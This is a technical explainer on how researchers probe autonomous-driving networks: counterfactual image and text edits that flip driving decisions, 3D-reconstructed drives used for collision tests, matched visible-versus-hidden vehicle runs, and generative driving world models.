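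The two studies also tested different versions of the model. The Check-Up used Alpamayo-1.5, which had additional training by reinforcement learning. Neither study tested Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026. The Check-Up also selects pedestrians near the car's path, while Counter-nuScenes averages over everyone in view, including people on the pavement who shouldn't affect the plan. Researchers could make the results easier to compare by selecting the people in Counter-nuScenes who stand in the car's path and measuring whether the model leaves more clearance over the first 2.5 seconds when they are visible than when they are erased.

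## What is the smallest change to a scene that flips a driving decision?

The answer depends on the network and the scene. Researchers look for it with a program that searches for the smallest edit that reverses the network's decision. The edited scene is called a counterfactual explanation of the decision. In the tests described so far, a person chose what to change, whereas a search can find changes that nobody thought to test. For one network trained to judge whether a car could move forward, green gleams on the fronts of buildings were enough to change its decision from "stop" to "go".

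### What the search minimises

The program looks for an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

L_decision(M(x), y) + λ · L_dist(x, x₀)

M is the network, x₀ is the original image and y is the decision the researchers want, such as "go" when the network's original output was "stop". The first term is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to y. The second term is the distance between the new image and the original, weighted by λ.

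Suppose the network gives "go" a probability of 10%, so the first term starts at 2.3. Turning the light green raises the probability to 90% at a distance of 2, and repainting the whole street raises it to 99% at a distance of 10. With λ = 0.3, the sums are 2.3 for the original, 0.7 for the green light and 3.0 for the repainted street, so the green light is the best choice. With λ = 2, the sum for the green light rises to 4.1, and the best choice is to leave the image unchanged.

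In practice the program takes small steps, each in the direction that reduces the sum fastest. It therefore needs access to the network's weights, and it can stop at a change that is smaller than similar changes but not the smallest possible.

### Why a search over pixels produces noise

A colour image of 512 × 256 pixels contains 393,216 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by a single brightness level shifts the network's score for "go" by only 0.00001. If these effects add up, changing all of them in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 3.9, enough to raise the probability of "go" from 12% to 87%. Nobody would see a difference between the two images. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and it's useless as an explanation because the change doesn't correspond to anything on the road.

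Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in what the change means to a person. The sum above has no term for meaning, so researchers have to supply it by restricting the images the program may consider.

They usually do this with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a latent code, z) into a realistic image. The program then searches over codes instead of pixels:

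L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z₀)

G(z) is the generated image and z₀ is the code that best reproduces the original. Changing the code might recolour a car or make the road look wet, but it can't easily add an arbitrary pattern of faint speckles. How well this restriction works depends on the generator, and a visible change can still be irrelevant to a driver.

### STEEX: new appearances in a fixed layout

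*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of search for complex street scenes. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building.
2. An encoder summarises the appearance of each class in one vector.
3. A generator called SEAN redraws the image from the class layout and the vectors.
4. The program adjusts the vectors for 100 steps, with the layout and all the networks held fixed.

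The tested network was an image classifier that chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". It was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 driving scenes in which people had marked the possible actions.

The search flipped the decision in more than 99.5% of cases, both for this classifier and for four face classifiers. Jacob and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. *STEEX* scored 58.8 on the driving images, while one earlier method scored 141.6 and another produced almost uniformly grey images. The driving images were still much less realistic than *STEEX*'s faces, which scored between 10.2 and 26.8.

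In one scene, the car was waiting at a red light behind another stopped car. The search turned the light green and switched off the other car's brake lights, so it was unclear whether both changes were needed. The researchers ran the search again and allowed it to alter only the traffic light. Changing the light alone flipped the decision to "move forward", even though the stopped car still blocked the way.

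This second search rules out a network that stops for either cue alone, since the brake lights would have kept it at "stop". The network might still need both cues together, or it might respond only to the traffic light. A third search, restricted to the car, would help to distinguish these two possibilities, although *STEEX* could change only the car's appearance because it can't remove the car from the layout.

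The gleams on buildings came from the same kind of search, restricted so that only buildings could change. Green gleams on their fronts flipped the decision to "move forward" and red ones flipped it to "stop". The classifier seems to have learned to rely on patches of red and green, and too little on where they are. Even with the search restricted to one class, the rest of the picture differed slightly from the original, because the generator's copy already contained small errors.

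Jacob and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, but only on faces. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a person was young, each from a different third of the picture, and measured which vectors the search changed most. These were the vectors for the hat, hair and background with the classifier trained on the top third, and for the neck, necklace and clothes with the one trained on the bottom third. The search therefore found the right part of the image in each case.

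### OCTET: moving, adding and removing objects

*STEEX* can't show whether the distance to the car ahead matters, because it never moves anything. Its vectors also describe whole classes, so it tends to change every car even when only one matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces *STEEX*'s generator with BlobGAN, which describes an image as a set of blobs, 40 in this case. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and rotation, and a vector for its style. BlobGAN learns to divide scenes into blobs without labels. A blob disappears from the image if its size falls to zero or below, so the search can add and remove objects as well as move them.

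The distance penalty also changed, from a sum of squared changes in *STEEX* to a sum of absolute changes in *OCTET*, which favours changing few things. Suppose the network's score for "go" has to rise by 1. Moving car A by one unit raises it by 1, and moving car B by one unit raises it by 0.5. The squared penalty is smallest when A moves by 0.8 and B by 0.4, which gives a penalty of 0.8, compared with 1 for moving A alone. The absolute penalty is smallest when A moves by 1 and B stays where it is, which is much easier to interpret.

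Before the search starts, the program has to find blobs that reproduce the original photograph. An encoder makes a first estimate, and an optimisation then improves it. The optimisation also keeps the classifier's internal features for the copy close to those for the real photograph. Otherwise the classifier's decision might change on the copy before the search had altered anything.

Zemni and colleagues tested classifiers that judged whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Between about 80% and 100% of *OCTET*'s images flipped the decision, depending on the weight λ, and they were more realistic than *STEEX*'s. The search showed that the distance to the car ahead influenced the decisions about moving forward and stopping. When the search could change only styles, it altered the brake lights instead. The absence of a continuous line on the road seemed crucial for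 left turns.

A user can also restrict the search to one object, or to blobs that are currently invisible. In one scene, the car ahead appeared to be braking, but the classifier didn't choose "stop". The search found that the classifier would have chosen "stop" if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer, or if a second car with brake lights had appeared elsewhere. The researchers had not expected the second result.

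The method also works on networks that don't make driving decisions. For a network that marks the drivable part of the road, the researchers drew the drivable area they wanted it to mark, then searched for a street image that would produce that result. The resulting images suggested that the network treats a lane across a broken white line as drivable, but not one across a double yellow line.

### Do the images help people find a flaw?

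Zemni and colleagues deliberately built a flaw into a classifier that judged whether the car could turn right. A car on either side of the road could influence its decision, although only obstacles on the right should have mattered. Forty people then looked at a series of images and the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw a counterfactual image for each original.

Afterwards, everyone predicted the classifier's decisions on new images. Those who had seen the counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). When asked to describe what they had understood, 65% of the first group and nobody in the second used the word "left", which the researchers counted as finding the flaw.

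This is good evidence that the images are better than no explanation. The study didn't compare them with a saliency map or a simple test of removing cars one at a time, so it can't show that a search is the best way to find such a flaw. A third of the people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the flaw.

### From single images to general rules

Later methods often use diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. According to Zemni and colleagues, the early diffusion methods DIME and DVCE produced better-looking images than previous generators but gave users less control over the kind of change. Both methods explained classifiers of simple images, such as faces or single centred objects. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) combines a diffusion model with a separate code for each object, so a search can again target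 one object or part of it.

Even with better images, each explanation applies to only one scene. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) reports that a single direction in a generator's latent space can produce counterfactuals for a whole image dataset, even without access to the classifier's internals.

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a rule in words from many separate counterfactuals. It first runs an existing counterfactual search method on many images. A vision-language model then describes the difference between each original and its counterfactual, and a language model looks for patterns in the descriptions. One description might read "a red metal ball became brown". That description alone can't show whether the classifier relies on red objects, red metal objects or brown ones, but the other descriptions narrow this down.

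Either model can invent a pattern, so the last stage tests each proposed rule. It starts with a cheap check on unedited images, which measures how much the presence of a concept c reveals about the decision y:

DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

I is the information that c and y share, and H is the uncertainty about whether c is present. Suppose half of the images contain a car on the left, and the classifier says "cannot turn right" for 80% of those and 40% of the rest. DI is then about 0.12. A DI of 1 would mean that you could always tell from the decision whether a car is there.

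This could be only a correlation, since streets with a car on the left may also have more traffic on the right. To test this for the rules that pass, an image editor adds the concept to images without it and removes it from images with it. If adding a car on the left raised the share of "cannot turn right" decisions only from 40% to 42%, most of the correlation would have to come from something else.

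For a driving classifier, *GIFT* produced the rule that a car in the left lane can lead to "cannot turn right", the same kind of flaw that Zemni and colleagues had planted. The final check is an ordinary scene intervention like those in earlier sections, and the search suggests which interventions to run. But the earlier check, which takes little compute, can discard a real cause. Suppose a classifier stops for either a red light or a lead car, and every image without a red light has a lead car. The classifier then stops in every image, so the presence of a red light doesn't help predict its decision, and *GIFT* never tests the light by editing it.

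*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a newer related method, needs no input images. It optimises text prompts until a diffusion model generates images that strongly activate the classifier, then uses a language model to describe what the classifier responds to.

### Using saliency to place the edit

*STEEX* and *OCTET* let a user decide which parts of the scene may change. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, argue that this can miss a smaller change elsewhere. They let a saliency map decide. The map comes from Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's gradients to score each region of the image. A generator receives the image, the map and the desired decision, and produces the edited image directly. During training, it pays a penalty for changes outside the salient regions:

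L_fuse = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

Here x′ is the edited image, s is the saliency of each pixel from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. A change to a pixel counts in full where s is 0 and not at all where s is 1.

On a stop/go classifier trained on BDD-OIA, *SAFE* flipped 93.8% of decisions, compared with 55.1% for a similar generator without the saliency map. In one image, it faded out the car ahead to change "stop" to "go". In another, it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow car and turned a street sign into a green light, so the result doesn't show which of the three changes mattered.

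Samadi and colleagues report an FID of 28.45, against 61.35 for *STEEX* and 54.95 for *OCTET*. The comparison is unreliable because they took the other two scores from the original papers, where the images had four times as many pixels. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 5 also increased the average pixel change from 0.021 to 0.026, although they write that a heavier weight keeps the result closer to the original image.

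A more serious problem is circular reasoning. The penalty pushes the edits towards salient regions whatever the classifier relies on, yet the researchers take the concentration of edits on important features, such as cars and pedestrians, as a sign that the classifier has learned to focus on relevant things. If Grad-CAM misses the gleam on a building, *SAFE* will tend to miss it too. A search that ignores the saliency map would be a better check on both methods.

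### Editing a description in words

Some planners take text as input, which makes the edits easier to read. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) searches for small changes to written descriptions of highway scenes. The planner, LC-LLM, is a language model trained to turn such a description into a lane-change decision and a trajectory. The search may change only the words that vary between scenes, such as vehicle types, speeds and positions.

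A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector. The easiest way to flip the driving decision is to shift these vectors freely and replace each with the nearest real word, but the result is often garbled text, the counterpart of adversarial noise in images. *DRIV-EX* uses the shifted vectors only as a guide. A version of the language model without the driving training rewrites the scene description word by word, favoring words close to both the shifted vectors and the original text.

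The table shows results for a planner built on Llama 3. An edit is usable if it flips the decision, fits the format of the descriptions and stays very close to the original.

| Search method | Edits that flip the decision | Usable edits |
|---|---|---|
| DAB | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| PEZ | 97.3% | 45.3% |
| GCG | 98.7% | 58.7% |
| *DRIV-EX* | 64.0% | 61.3% |

*DRIV-EX* flips far fewer decisions, but almost all its flips are usable. Its lead over GCG is small here but much larger for a planner built on Mistral (69.4% against 20.4%). The other methods' flip rates show that a success rate near 100% is weak evidence of a good explanation.

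Cardiel and colleagues then trained two planners with planted shortcuts. One chose its manoeuvre based on whether the ego vehicle was a car or a truck. *DRIV-EX* changed the vehicle type in 89.5% of test cases and other words in only 8.0%. The other relied on the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds, which has no bearing on safety. *DRIV-EX* changed those digits in 52.9% of cases and other words in 5.3%. In 34.0%, the new digit matched the planted rule, so a researcher who didn't know the rule would have had to work it out from a minority of the edits.

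### The lateral-velocity shortcut

The search also exposed a shortcut that nobody had planted. Cardiel and colleagues selected scenes where the recorded manoeuvre would lead to a collision within four seconds if speeds stayed constant, but the planner chose a safe one. They then used *DRIV-EX* to search for scene changes that would make the planner choose the dangerous manoeuvre.

In 33 successful edits that changed "keep lane" to a right lane change with a collision, the words altered most often were those giving the ego vehicle's sideways speed, which changed in more than half of the edits. The original values were between −0.43 and 0, where negative means rightwards, and the new ones were between −4.0 and −0.47. Rapid movement to the right apparently makes the planner continue right, even when another vehicle is in the way.

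This resembles the networks that keep braking because they are already braking. It is less strange than relying on the last digit of a speed, because a car moving quickly to the right usually is changing lanes. "Right lane change" may well be a correct prediction of what the driver will do next, but the same output is a fault when the planner controls the car and could still steer back.

The researchers retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration as inputs. Collisions on the validation set fell from 753 to 736, about 3.1% of scenes in both cases. This difference is too small to show that the shortcut had been causing many of the collisions. Removing all speed and acceleration inputs lowered collisions to 631 but nearly doubled the error in predicted forward movement. That version also lost the speeds of other vehicles, so its lower collision count can't be attributed to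 removing the sideways shortcut.

*DRIV-EX* can't insert a vehicle, because the edited description must be the same length as the original. It also measures the size of an edit by the distance between words rather than between physical quantities. In one example, it lowered another vehicle's speed from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h and adjusted the ego vehicle's forward speed, which made the planner choose a collision. A driver would call that a small change, but the search has no rule that treats 93 km/h as closer than 18 km/h to the original 98 km/h.

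### How much one flip proves

A flip shows that a change was enough to alter the decision in one scene, with everything else held fixed. Other changes might also have flipped it, and the same change might not flip it at another junction. But unlike a test that removes objects one at a time, a search can change the traffic light and the lead car together, and so reveal that a network stops for either one.

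The size of the change in the network's output matters as well as the size of the edit. If a classifier gives "go" a probability of 49%, a faint gleam that adds two percentage points flips the decision. In a scene that starts at 5%, the same gleam wouldn't change the decision. Researchers should report the probabilities before and after the edit, and try the same edit in scenes where the probability isn't close to 50%.

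A failed search is even weaker evidence, because the method may be unable to make the relevant change. *STEEX* cannot show that a classifier responds to a car's position, and *OCTET* can isolate a distant traffic light only if the generator represents it with a separate blob. Even when a search succeeds, artifacts from the generator may cause part of the effect.

### From a stop/go classifier to a planner

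The image classifiers in these studies take a single picture as input, without the car's speed or route. Their training labels describe which actions are possible, so "stop" and "move forward" can both be correct. The finding about gleams on buildings comes from one such classifier, so it doesn't show that a released driving model has the same weakness.

Applying the search to a planner requires a new definition of the target decision. Suppose a planner intends to stop for a pedestrian after 16 m, and researchers want to know what would make it cover at least 24 m in the same four seconds. They could use

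L_decision = max(0, 24 m − planned distance)

This term is zero once the plan is long enough, and the distance penalty then keeps the change small. The planner's random sampling would also have to be controlled, or the search might find a plan that is long enough only by chance.

The generator is a harder problem. A planner such as Alpamayo-1.5 receives several frames from several cameras, so an edit that moves a car in one image has to move it consistently in all the others. The designer of the search would also have to decide whether the ego car's motion may change. If so, the smallest edit could well be to the speed input alone, because that input has such a strong influence on the plan. With the motion fixed, the search might have to alter the street drastically before the plan changes.

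## Can a recorded drive be rebuilt in 3D, edited and driven again?

Yes, software can turn the images from a recorded drive into a 3D model of the street. A tester can then delete a car from the model, add one or send one along a new path. All the camera views come from the same model, so the change is consistent across cameras and over time. The tester can also let the driving network steer, because the model can supply images from places the recording car never visited. These images get worse farther from the recorded path, and current systems handle vehicles much better than pedestrians.

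### From a recording to an editable scene

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that stores a single scene. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. To compute one pixel of a new image, the program queries the network at many points along a line from the camera through that pixel. It then blends the colours so that dense points hide what lies behind them. Training adjusts the network until its images match the recorded ones.

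3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of fuzzy ellipsoids instead, often several million. Each has a centre μ, a matrix Σ that sets its size, shape and orientation, an opacity α and a colour. Its strength at a point x is

G(x) = α · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The program projects the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts them from near to far and blends their colours c:

C = Σ_i c_i α′_i Π_{j<i} (1 − α′_j)

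C is the colour of the pixel and α′ is an ellipsoid's opacity at that pixel. If part of a red car with an opacity of 0.9 lies in front of an opaque grey wall, the pixel is 90% red and 10% grey. Without the car's ellipsoids, the pixel is entirely grey. Splatting is also fast. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used it to render 89 images per second, compared with 2.6 for NeuRAD, a NeRF-based renderer, on the same graphics card.

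The software models each vehicle separately from the static street and attaches it to a 3D box. Deleting a box removes its vehicle, adding a box inserts one, and changing a box's path reroutes its vehicle. The renderer then produces new images for every camera, and NeuRAD can also produce new laser-scanner data.

The model can contain only what the cameras recorded. A moving car usually uncovers the road behind it, but the ground under a car that stays parked may never be visible. If the cameras pass a car on only one side, they don't record its far side. NeuRAD can fill in the far side by mirroring the visible one. Zhou and colleagues instead insert cars from a set of more than 100 photographed from all sides, and place soft dark ellipsoids under them as shadows.

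Lane markings in a reconstructed scene can bend when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, so Zhou and colleagues forced the road surface to be nearly flat over short distances. This made images slightly less accurate near the recorded viewpoints but clearly more realistic from shifted ones. Checking a reconstruction only against recorded images can therefore favour the model that is worse for closed-loop driving.

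Once the scene is ready, the simulator repeats four steps:

1. The renderer produces camera images for the ego vehicle's current position.
2. The driving network plans a trajectory.
3. A controller converts the plan into steering and acceleration.
4. A simple model of the car's motion calculates its next position.

### NeuroNCAP's collision scenarios

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) was an early public simulator of this kind, with tests modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. It takes 14 drives from nuScenes, removes all the moving road users and puts one of the removed vehicles back on a collision course. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, the two collide after about four seconds.

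There are three types of scenario:

- **Stationary:** a vehicle stands in the ego lane. The network can brake or steer around it.
- **Frontal:** an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the ego lane. Braking only softens the crash, so the network has to steer.
- **Side:** a vehicle crosses from the side. The network can brake, or steer slightly and pass it.

The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

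4 · max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)

where v_i is the speed of the impact and v_r is what it would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Suppose two cars approach each other at 10 m/s each, so v_r is 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill and the other car hits it at 10 m/s, the score is 2.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two planners that also detect other road users and predict their movements. They ran each with and without a post-processing step, in which a separate optimiser moves the planned positions away from where the network predicts other road users will be. UniAD normally includes this step, and they added a version of it to VAD. They compared both planners with a simple rule that keeps the car at constant speed and brakes for any detected object less than two seconds ahead in its path.

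| Planner | Average score | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, frontal | Collisions, side | Collisions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 2.67 | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
| UniAD without post-processing | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| VAD without post-processing | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
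| UniAD with post-processing | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD with post-processing | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Without post-processing, both planners usually drove into a stationary vehicle. The scores imply that when they did crash, their average impact speed was at most about 7% lower than if they had done nothing. The networks' plans made little use of their detections, even though the same detections were good enough for the braking rule to avoid the vehicle more than 90% of the time.

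Post-processing helped most with stationary vehicles. It adjusts each planned position separately and doesn't fully account for the car's size, so some corrections were too small and led to glancing collisions. In other cases it steered the car into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

### Later results on the same benchmark

*VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025) tested VaVAM, a planner built on a model that learned to predict driving video. With only a front camera and no post-processing, VaVAM scored 2.46 and collided in 57.9% of runs. It did better than the 2024 planners in frontal scenarios, with a collision rate of 56.8%, but it seldom braked hard or stopped completely, even for a bus standing in the middle of the road.

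Some vision-language-action models had similar collision rates. *PrismAD* (2026) lists 65.5% for Impromptu-VLA and 59.4% for the best version of Reasoning-VLA, both higher than the rate for VAD with post-processing.

More recent planners still usually detect the vehicles they crash into. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) counted a vehicle as detected if the planner had detected it in at least half of the observations between 5 and 35 m. By that measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

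Conversely, in 10.2% of the stationary runs, DiffusionDrive failed this detection test but didn't crash. It may have slowed for another reason, or stopped so far away that the vehicle remained hard to detect. The planner can also use image features that don't produce a detection, so these runs don't show whether it was responding to the vehicle.

### HUGSIM and reactive traffic

Zhou and colleagues built HUGSIM, a simulator that covers longer routes and includes attackers, vehicles programmed to try to hit the ego vehicle. An attacker predicts the ego vehicle's path, chooses the path that brings it closest and updates that choice during the run. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes HUGSIM's 436 public scenarios. The 80 easy ones add no vehicles, and the 157 medium ones typically add one that drives at constant speed. The 96 hard ones add more obstructive vehicles, including some attackers, and the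 103 extreme ones use attackers throughout.

At each moment, the simulator calculates

HD_t = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 2 · COM) / 7

NC is zero if the car collides, DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area, TTC measures its safety margin in time, and COM measures comfort. The final HD-Score is the average HD_t multiplied by the share of the route completed. The multiplication prevents a car that stands still from scoring well (*MORE*, 2026). A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then stops for good scores about 0.5.

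Zhou and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and a third planner, LTF, and all three had trouble even with the easy scenarios. The planners often detected a vehicle ahead but swerved sharply only when they were very close to it. They also kept predicting drivable road ahead when there was none. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to recorded drives, in which the road ahead is almost always clear.

The HUGSIM benchmark remains difficult. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports that a planner not trained in HUGSIM scored an HD-Score of 30.1 out of 100 and completed 47.0% of the route. Older results may not be comparable with those in newer papers such as *DriveWLA* (2026), which use a corrected evaluator and controller.

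### Training on edited drives

Researchers also use edited reconstructions to train planners. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt 53 ordinary nuScenes drives with a splatting method called Street Gaussians. A path-planning algorithm then looked for a route that would make another vehicle collide with the ego vehicle, and found one in 979 of 1,060 attempts. For each of these routes, the program also computed a swerve or braking manoeuvre that would avoid the collision, and the driving planner learned to imitate it.

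Producing usable images of a dangerous path was harder than finding one. The researchers rejected vehicles that the cameras hadn't recorded from the necessary angles and used a diffusion model to repair damaged renderings. Of the 259 varied scenarios they selected to render, 188 passed the final checks, which included inspection by eye. Rebuilding a drive took about an hour, but each additional scenario took less than three minutes.

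Theocharous and colleagues trained UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 of these scenarios mixed with ordinary drives, then tested them on NeuroNCAP, which uses a different renderer. Seyam and colleagues searched for situations in which a particular planner would fail and rendered 50 of them per planner as generated video. *PrismAD* gave the planners separate components for road layout, other road users and the ego vehicle's intentions.

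| Planner | Study | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| SparseDrive | *PrismAD* | 93.9% | 82.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | *PrismAD* | 51.9% | 44.1% |

The "before" figures for SparseDrive range from 28.0% to 93.9% on nominally the same benchmark. Different checkpoints or settings might explain this. Comparisons within a row are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

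Of the two planners that Theocharous and colleagues trained, only SparseDrive improved in all three types of scenario. UniAD's collisions with stationary vehicles fell from 33.1% to 23.1%, but its frontal and side collisions rose slightly. Open-loop results did not predict this difference. On 20 dangerous scenarios held back from training, UniAD's error after three seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 m, while SparseDrive's rose from 2.0 to 2.4 m.

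SparseDrive chooses from a list of typical manoeuvres, and the researchers had added evasive ones to it. They suggest this made the training easier to use, although they didn't test this directly. The longer list alone raised collisions to 57.0%, so the improvement also required the training. The 28.2% may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the stage of SparseDrive's training at which closed-loop performance peaked.

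### Stress tests and reliance tests

NeuroNCAP is a stress test that measures whether a planner crashes in a dangerous situation. A reliance test instead measures whether the inserted vehicle changes what the planner does. This requires a matched run in which everything is the same except that the planner can't see the vehicle.

A planner can pass a stress test without responding to the dangerous vehicle. Bartoccioni and colleagues accidentally produced a noisy model that drove off the road and so never met the dangerous vehicles. It scored above 4.0 out of 5, higher than any planner in the 2024 tests. The researchers therefore proposed also measuring how far the car strays from its intended path and how much closer it gets to its destination.

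These extra measures affect how VaVAM's results can be interpreted. In frontal scenarios, the smallest version's collision rate rose from 44.4% when trained on 38,000 examples to 50.0% when trained on 139,000, while its average distance from the intended path fell from 2.6 to 2.0 m. Bartoccioni and colleagues suggest that more training makes the model follow the path too rigidly. The less trained model may have been better at avoiding the oncoming vehicle, or it may have drifted off the path more often and missed the vehicle by chance.

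SparseDrive's improvement after training on *CriticalScenes* is similarly ambiguous. On ordinary nuScenes drives, its error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m. The model may have learned to respond to dangerous vehicles, or it may now brake and swerve more often whatever is ahead. The DiffusionDrive model that Seyam and colleagues trained is less likely to have changed in this general way, since its average error on ordinary drives rose only from 0.574 to 0.580 m. But that was an open-loop test on different scenes, so it can't replace a matched run.

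The NeuroNCAP, *CriticalScenes* and Seyam studies report no baseline runs without the inserted vehicle. HUGSIM's easy level comes closer to providing that baseline because it adds no vehicle, but the published scores are averages over different numbers of scenarios at each level and don't pair individual runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues paired their routes in *Fail2Drive*, but they used CARLA's artificial streets.

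### Adding the matched run

The missing run would be easy to add to NeuroNCAP. The simulator already removes the original moving traffic, and the inserted vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does. A tester could run each scenario twice with the same starting position, speed, route command and random seeds. In the second run, the renderer would leave the inserted vehicle and its shadow out of every image, including those the planner receives before the test begins. The simulator would still track the hidden vehicle's position and record whether the ego vehicle would have hit it.

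| Vehicle visible | Vehicle hidden | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids it | Hits it | Seeing the vehicle prevented the collision |
| Avoids it | Avoids it | The planner would have missed it anyway |
| Hits it | Hits it | Any response was too weak or too late |
| Hits it | Avoids it | Seeing the vehicle led to the collision |

Suppose two planners each hit a visible vehicle in 30 of 100 runs, so they have the same stress-test result. When the vehicle is hidden from them, the first planner hits it in 95 runs and the second still hits it in 30. Seeing the vehicle therefore lowered the first planner's collision rate by 65 percentage points and left the second's unchanged. A planner can respond to the vehicle and still hit it, so the tester should also compare the trajectories each planner plans with the vehicle visible and hidden, before the car's positions in the two runs diverge.

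Results are more useful when they include the paired runs of each scene as well as the totals. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports both, though it changes the car instead of the scene. It runs the same 150 scenes with and without an emergency brake in AlpaSim, a reconstruction-based simulator from NVIDIA. Without the brake, 35 scenes had an at-fault collision. With it, 26 of those scenes had none, but in 11 of those 26 another vehicle hit the car from behind. The brake also led to at-fault collisions in 3 of the 65 scenes that had earned full marks without it.

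Even a matched run doesn't prove that the planner would respond the same way to a real vehicle, because a camera-based planner in a simulator such as *RECAST* (2026) receives only rendered images.

Reactive traffic makes the two runs harder to match. In HUGSIM, hiding an attacker would change its path because the ego vehicle would drive differently, so the tester should record the attacker's path in one run and replay it in the other. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), the surrounding cars also react to one another. If they still brake for the hidden vehicle, the planner can respond to their braking. If they ignore it, the traffic around the planner's car differs between runs, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the hidden vehicle.

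## Can a generative world model show what would have happened?

A generative world model can only partly show what would have happened. It can show something that could have happened if the ego vehicle had acted differently, but it usually receives only the part of the recording before the action changes, so it may leave out events that actually followed. For testing what a driving network relies on, it matters more whether the original and changed videos differ only in what the tester meant to change.

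A driving world model predicts future video or scene states, often from the ego vehicle's actions. A 3D reconstruction contains only what the cameras recorded, whereas a world model has learned from many drives what streets and traffic look like, and it fills in whatever is missing with invented content. NVIDIA gives the example of a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight. A world model can also add road users that no camera recorded, and in some models the surrounding traffic reacts to the ego vehicle.

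### Boxes, actions and words

Boxes and maps give the tester the most exact control. The tester supplies the lanes and a 3D box for each vehicle at every moment, and the model generates a street that fits them. But the vehicles then follow paths fixed in advance. If the boxes come from a recording and the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls such false collisions the ghost effect. A separate traffic simulator can update the boxes during the drive, but then the reactions come from that simulator and not from the world model.

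Other models receive only the ego vehicle's actions and predict how everyone else will move. This lets traffic react, but the tester can't control individual vehicles, and some models partly ignore the requested action. CausalDrive adds a text prompt describing how the other drivers behave. With the same first image and ego trajectory nudging into a junction, one prompt makes the other drivers yield and another makes them rush. The prompt affects all the traffic at once, so it can't make only one driver aggressive.

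*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) generates the camera video together with a simple overhead map of the scene. The map has a fixed scale of about 7 pixels per metre, so driving 5 m forward shifts it by about 35 pixels. The program shifts and rotates the latest map along the requested trajectory and gives the result to the model as a guide.

The camera in the generated video still doesn't follow the requested path exactly. On NVIDIA's recordings, its path differed from the real one by 3.8 m on average, compared with 5.9 m for a similar model without the map. Measurement error may account for part of these differences, because the researchers had to estimate both paths from video. Even so, a small change in the requested path may not appear accurately in the images.

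### What current systems let a tester change

Waymo (2026) presented its world model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 3's successor in October in *Genie 4*. The British company Wayve has its own series of models, and its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists the second model's controls. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model that produces seven matching camera views.

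| System | What the tester can set | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Ego actions, road layout, traffic signals, behaviour of other road users, weather and time of day, or a whole scene in words | Camera and lidar data |
| GAIA-2 | Ego speed and curvature, region, weather, time of day, road features, position, direction and size of other road users | Surround camera video |
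| HelloWorld | Ego position and direction, detailed road map, 3D boxes | Seven camera views and lidar data |
| CausalDrive | Ego trajectory, description of how people drive | Front camera video |
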